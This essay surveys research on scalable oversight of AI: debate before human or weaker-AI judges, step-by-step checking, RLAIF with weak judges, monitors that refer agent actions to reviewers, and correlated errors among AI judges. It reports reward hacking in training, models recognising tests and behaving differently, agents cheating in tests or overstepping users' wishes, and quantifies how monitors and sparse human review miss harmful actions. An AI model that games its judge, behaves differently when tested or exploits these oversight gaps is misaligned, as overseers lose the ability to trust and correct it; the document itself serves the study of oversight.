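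In debate, two equally capable models argue before a human judge. The method assumes that the judge is competent and that a falsehood is harder to defend than the truth when an able opponent is looking for mistakes. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites an earlier suggestion that debate helps only judges above a certain level of ability. Experiments up to 2024 found that debate helped when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, but gave no consistent benefit otherwise.

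In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views and half were sceptics. Debates between two copies of GPT-4o raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a single AI adviser, which argued for the right answer half the time, accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%. Each judgement took about 11 minutes.

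*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that people who check an AI's answer today often have to decide whether to accept what one model tells them, as the participants with a single adviser did. But real models are wrong much less than half the time. In Rahman and colleagues' data, people with a single adviser were right in about 84% of sessions when the adviser was right and 37% when it was wrong. If those rates held, people would judge correctly more often with a single adviser than with debate whenever the adviser was wrong less than about 30% of the time. Debate would still be better for catching the adviser's mistakes, which is the purpose of oversight.

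Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment with newer models and less familiar topics, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They recruited 507 people and chose ten scientific and technical topics, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, with three turns of up to 100 words each, so a debate takes about three minutes to read. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and fell slightly, from 51.3% to 48.8%, after a conversation with a single adviser.

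The gain in accuracy after debate is statistically significant, but the method may be less valuable than the gain suggests. People started at 41.3%, below the 50% expected from guessing, so they could have improved by changing their minds at random. With roughly 100 people in each condition, the final 57.6% is not clearly above chance. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, gave a higher accuracy of 65.3% but takes several times as much human time. Discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy.

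Reviewers' confidence can help a company decide where to spend that time. Among people who read a debate, including those who then discussed it, 61.3% were right. The 28% who were at least 85% confident were right three times out of four. A company could accept the confident verdicts and send the other cases to specialists, although a quarter of the verdicts it accepted would be wrong.

Replacing the human judge with a weaker AI would save all this time, but Carro and colleagues found no reliable benefit from debate in that setting. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

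### Breaking a task into checkable parts

If a task consists of many small steps, a person may be able to check one step without understanding the whole. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, prove how little checking this could take. One model writes out every step of a calculation. Another either accepts it or points to a step that is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For a calculation made up of s simple logical operations, the judge needs to read at most

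log₂(s) + 3

bits, where a bit is a single yes-or-no value. With a million operations that is about 23 bits: 20 to find the disputed step and 3 to check it. Doubling the length of the calculation adds just one bit.

The proof assumes that the opposing model finds any error, that every step has a definite right answer, and that the judge never makes a mistake. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* drops the last assumption and examines how often people get a check wrong. Because the verdict depends on one check, people who get 10% of checks wrong will also get the verdict wrong in 10% of disputes. A majority vote among three people would reduce this to 2.8%, but only if their mistakes were independent.

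Much real work doesn't divide into steps with definite answers. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of deciding how much an experiment on one model reveals about whether another model is secretly working against its developers. Experts may disagree, and a wrong answer can invalidate every conclusion that relies on it. Dividing the work still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true in safety research. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the evidence for checking a model's reasoning step by step comes mainly from mathematics and code, and says it is too early to rank these methods for AI agents.

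Without an opponent that finds the faulty step, a person has to check every step. Checking 50 steps at two minutes each takes 100 minutes, and someone who judges each step correctly 98% of the time gets all 50 right in 36% of tasks. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes that two models work together to reduce their disagreement to a simple question that a weaker judge can answer. This would save time, but if both models make the same mistake, there is no disagreement to bring to the judge.

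### Training a strong model on weaker supervision

A supervisor can also influence a model's behaviour during training, so that fewer answers need checking later. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a judge model grades another model's answers, and training makes highly graded answers more likely. Nobody reviews individual answers, so the human time per decision is close to zero. But people still have to choose the judge and check the quality of its grades. The method assumes that the judge's mistakes aren't systematic enough for a stronger model to learn to exploit.

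Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested that assumption at Google DeepMind. They trained a model on maths questions, using a smaller, weaker model as the judge to grade its answers. The grades kept rising, but after a while the share of correct answers began to fall, because the model was learning to convince the judge instead of solving the problems. When the researchers added a critic that argued against each answer, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when an automatic answer checker replaced the judge.

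In early trials, the critic won nearly every time by writing at length, so the researchers limited it to 150 words. The limit also left it less room to explain a complicated flaw.

The researchers could see accuracy falling only because they had the correct answers, which they did not use in training. A company training a model on work without an answer key would have seen only the rising grades. To detect the fall, it would have needed people to judge a sample of the answers correctly, which becomes harder as the model improves. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four types of oversight in which debate did best for a given gap in ability, but all four worked less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

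### Monitors that refer cases to people

A monitor triages AI output by scoring each answer or action and referring the doubtful ones to a person. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, this meant referring 280 of 1,918 sentences. Raters who saw search results and quotations managed about 15 sentences an hour, and the researchers collected about six ratings for each sentence. Each referred sentence therefore took roughly 25 minutes of human time, which is less than four minutes per sentence when averaged over all 1,918. Combining human ratings with AI was 3.6 percentage points more accurate than using AI alone, and each additional correct verdict took about 1.7 hours of human work.

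How many cases people must review depends on how well the system's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases but 29.6% of the other's. A company that compared only their accuracy would miss that one system needs almost a third more staff for review.

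Monitoring also depends on people recognising a problem when they see one. Anthropic's paid testers refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands planted among their agents' requests, so even a good monitor can be of little use if the reviewer approves nearly everything.

### A thousand agents and ten reviewers

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents that each take 500 actions a day, or 500,000 in all. Ten people who review 200 actions each see 2,000 of them, or 0.4%. If five of the day's actions are harmful, the chance that a random sample contains at least one is

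1 − (1 − 0.004)⁵ ≈ 2%

At that rate the reviewers would come across a harmful action about once every 50 days, after roughly 250 had taken place. Hiring improves this slowly:

| Reviewers | Share of actions reviewed | Chance of seeing at least one of the five |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4% | 2% |
| 100 | 4% | 18% |
| 500 | 20% | 67% |
| 1,127 | 45% | 95% |

Even with more reviewers than agents, the company would usually miss some of the five harmful actions. Reading whole sessions gives reviewers more context, but ten people can read only four agents' work in a day. If one agent took all five actions, reviewers would have a 0.4% chance of choosing it. Random samples are still useful for measuring common faults. If agents skip a required test in 1% of their actions, the daily sample will contain about 20 examples.

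The company has to rely on a monitor's recall to catch rare harm. In one test, Anthropic's classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. Here that rate would produce about 2,000 false alarms a day, as many as ten people can review. The classifier also missed 17% of the actions that went beyond what the user wanted. If the monitor missed harmful actions at that rate, and the misses were independent, it would flag about four of the five harmful actions a day on average, but it would miss at least one on 61% of days. It would need a recall of 99% to catch all five on 95% of days. If the five were similar, the misses would not be independent, and the monitor might catch all of them or none.

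The reviewers would find about one harmful action in every 500 that the monitor flagged. If they did no better than Anthropic's testers and could overrule the monitor, they would stop about one harmful action every two days, while the monitor alone would have stopped four a day. It may be safer to let the monitor block actions on its own and give the reviewers more time to examine fewer cases, the blocks that are disputed.

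The company can't use random samples to check whether its monitor catches 99% of harmful actions, because the samples would contain almost none. It could plant harmful actions instead. If it planted 300 and the monitor caught them all, the company could be 95% confident that the monitor misses no more than about 1% of actions of that kind. The test wouldn't cover kinds of harm that nobody thought to plant. When Anthropic had the firm Apollo Research attack its monitor, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after improvements, but Anthropic warns that the attacks were artificial and that the figure does not describe ordinary use.

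### What carries over from content moderation

As on a social media platform, the number of reviewers limits how sensitive the monitor can be. If the company doubles its agents and keeps ten reviewers, the monitor can refer only 0.2% of actions, so it needs a stricter threshold. Its recall then falls even though nobody has changed the software, as in the earlier triage example.

People who review only the cases a monitor flags don't see the ones it misses. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, built a monitor to find models that cheat in its tests. To estimate how much the monitor missed, staff ran it on examples of cheating that people had identified by hand. They still treat its count as a minimum because it may miss other cases. The estimate is also limited to the kind of evidence people could label, since the examples include only cheating they had noticed.

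An AI company can also lose its measurements without noticing. Facebook could not calculate some of its prevalence figures in 2020, but its managers knew that the reviewers had gone home. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* draws on interviews with 25 experts and identifies more than 20 ways in which current oversight could weaken. Developers don't routinely track many of the properties that oversight depends on, such as whether models reason in readable text, so some of this weakening could go unnoticed.

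### What is different about agents

An AI company has better records than a platform. It can log everything its agents do, so when someone discovers a new kind of harm, it can run a new monitor on old logs to look for earlier cases. It can also rerun a task from the same starting point to see whether a fault recurs, whereas a platform can't rerun a riot to see how different moderation would have affected it. But rerunning a task doesn't undo its original effects, and even if the company restores a deleted file, it can't recall an email that an agent has sent to a customer.

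Platforms also learn from millions of appeals and user reports. Few outsiders can complain about a flawed experiment or a security hole in internal code, because they don't know it exists. A customer may eventually report a fault in a finished product, but by then the company may have built a lot of work on it. Agent oversight therefore needs more deliberate checking to make up for the missing complaints.

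Missing an agent's harmful action can also do far more harm than missing an insult online, since one command can destroy a company's records. If 99 missed actions cost $100 each and another costs $10 million, average recall is a poor measure of the risk. Reid and colleagues note that people have fewer opportunities to intervene when agents fail. It makes sense to treat irreversible actions separately, by banning them or requiring a careful human decision before each one. Anthropic's monitor, for example, is designed never to approve sending a user's code or secrets to an outside destination.

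Models are also increasingly able to recognise tests and behave differently in them, so a good test result is weaker evidence about their ordinary work.

### When reviewer and reviewed make the same mistakes

A company might have several AI reviewers check each action and trust their agreement. How much that agreement is worth depends on whether they make different mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this with the formula

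effective number = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Their ten open-weight judges had a correlation of about 0.21, so together they provided as much independent evidence as 3.5 judges. Adding more judges like these could never raise the effective number above five.

The best models were more accurate but less independent. A GPT, a Claude and a Grok model each chose the better of two answers in 91% to 93% of cases, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Using different companies' models therefore provides less protection than it seems. Adding weaker models to a panel of frontier ones made the judges more independent, but the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three top models, so a company shouldn't choose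 a panel for its diversity alone.

A reviewer can also share errors with the model it reviews. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI judges overrate less accurate models, especially those from the same provider, because a judge accepts wrong answers that it would have given itself. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as their abilities improve. Using a different kind of software may not help, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and models built specifically to make such decisions tended to err on the same cases.

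People can share a model's blind spots, but those who judge a case without seeing the AI's answer at least don't copy its mistakes. A small set of independent human judgements is therefore more valuable than another AI vote. Hossain and colleagues use a small set of trusted labels to detect shared errors. The labels need not be perfect, because reversing up to 10% of them barely changed the estimated correlation.

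### Whether better AI reviewers make human capacity irrelevant

There is good evidence that AI reviewers can be more accurate than people. Anthropic's monitor blocked far more of the planted dangerous commands than the human testers did. In Rahman and colleagues' study, AI judges that simulated people with different backgrounds were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for the human judges. When AI reviewers are more accurate, employing more people to review individual cases is often pointless, and a company that insists on human approval for everything may make its oversight worse.

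The usual reply is that someone must validate the AI reviewers. Both comparisons depended on people who knew the right answers. Experts had checked the COVID-19 claims against scientific papers, and the commands in Anthropic's experiment were clearly dangerous. AI reviewers that are accurate on those cases may not be accurate on a new type of work.

Validation takes much less human time than reviewing every case, and AI can reduce it further. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) works out when it is worth having an AI judge a large sample and using human labels to correct its results. If the AI costs almost nothing to run, this saves human labels when

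A < θ(1 − θ)

where θ is the rate the company wants to estimate and A measures the uncertainty that remains, per human label, after the correction. For a rate of 10%, the right-hand side is 0.09. If A is 0.03, the company needs a third as many human labels as it would with a plain random sample. If the AI is a poor judge, A can exceed 0.09, and people should label the sample without it. The need for human labels disappears only if A is zero.

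Getting correct labels from people is the harder problem. Suppose an AI reviewer errs in 2% of yes-or-no cases and the people who validate it err in 5%. If their errors are independent, they will disagree in 6.8% of cases, mostly because the people are wrong. Halving the AI's error rate to 1% would only reduce disagreement to 5.9%, so the improvement would be hard to see. If people and the AI make the same mistakes, they will disagree less, and the AI will look better than it is. Better validation requires more careful labels, which take more time per case and more skilled people.

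Sometimes later events or an automatic check reveal the right answer. For example, a program passes or fails its tests, and a proof checker can confirm a proof. In those cases, people may have little to do beyond making sure that the check tests the right thing. Jain and colleagues argue that people will remain necessary for questions about what people want, since nobody else can settle them. Other judgements, such as how much an experiment reveals about a model's safety, have neither an automatic check nor an authority to settle them. Companies need skilled validators most for these judgements, and experts are also most likely to disagree about them.
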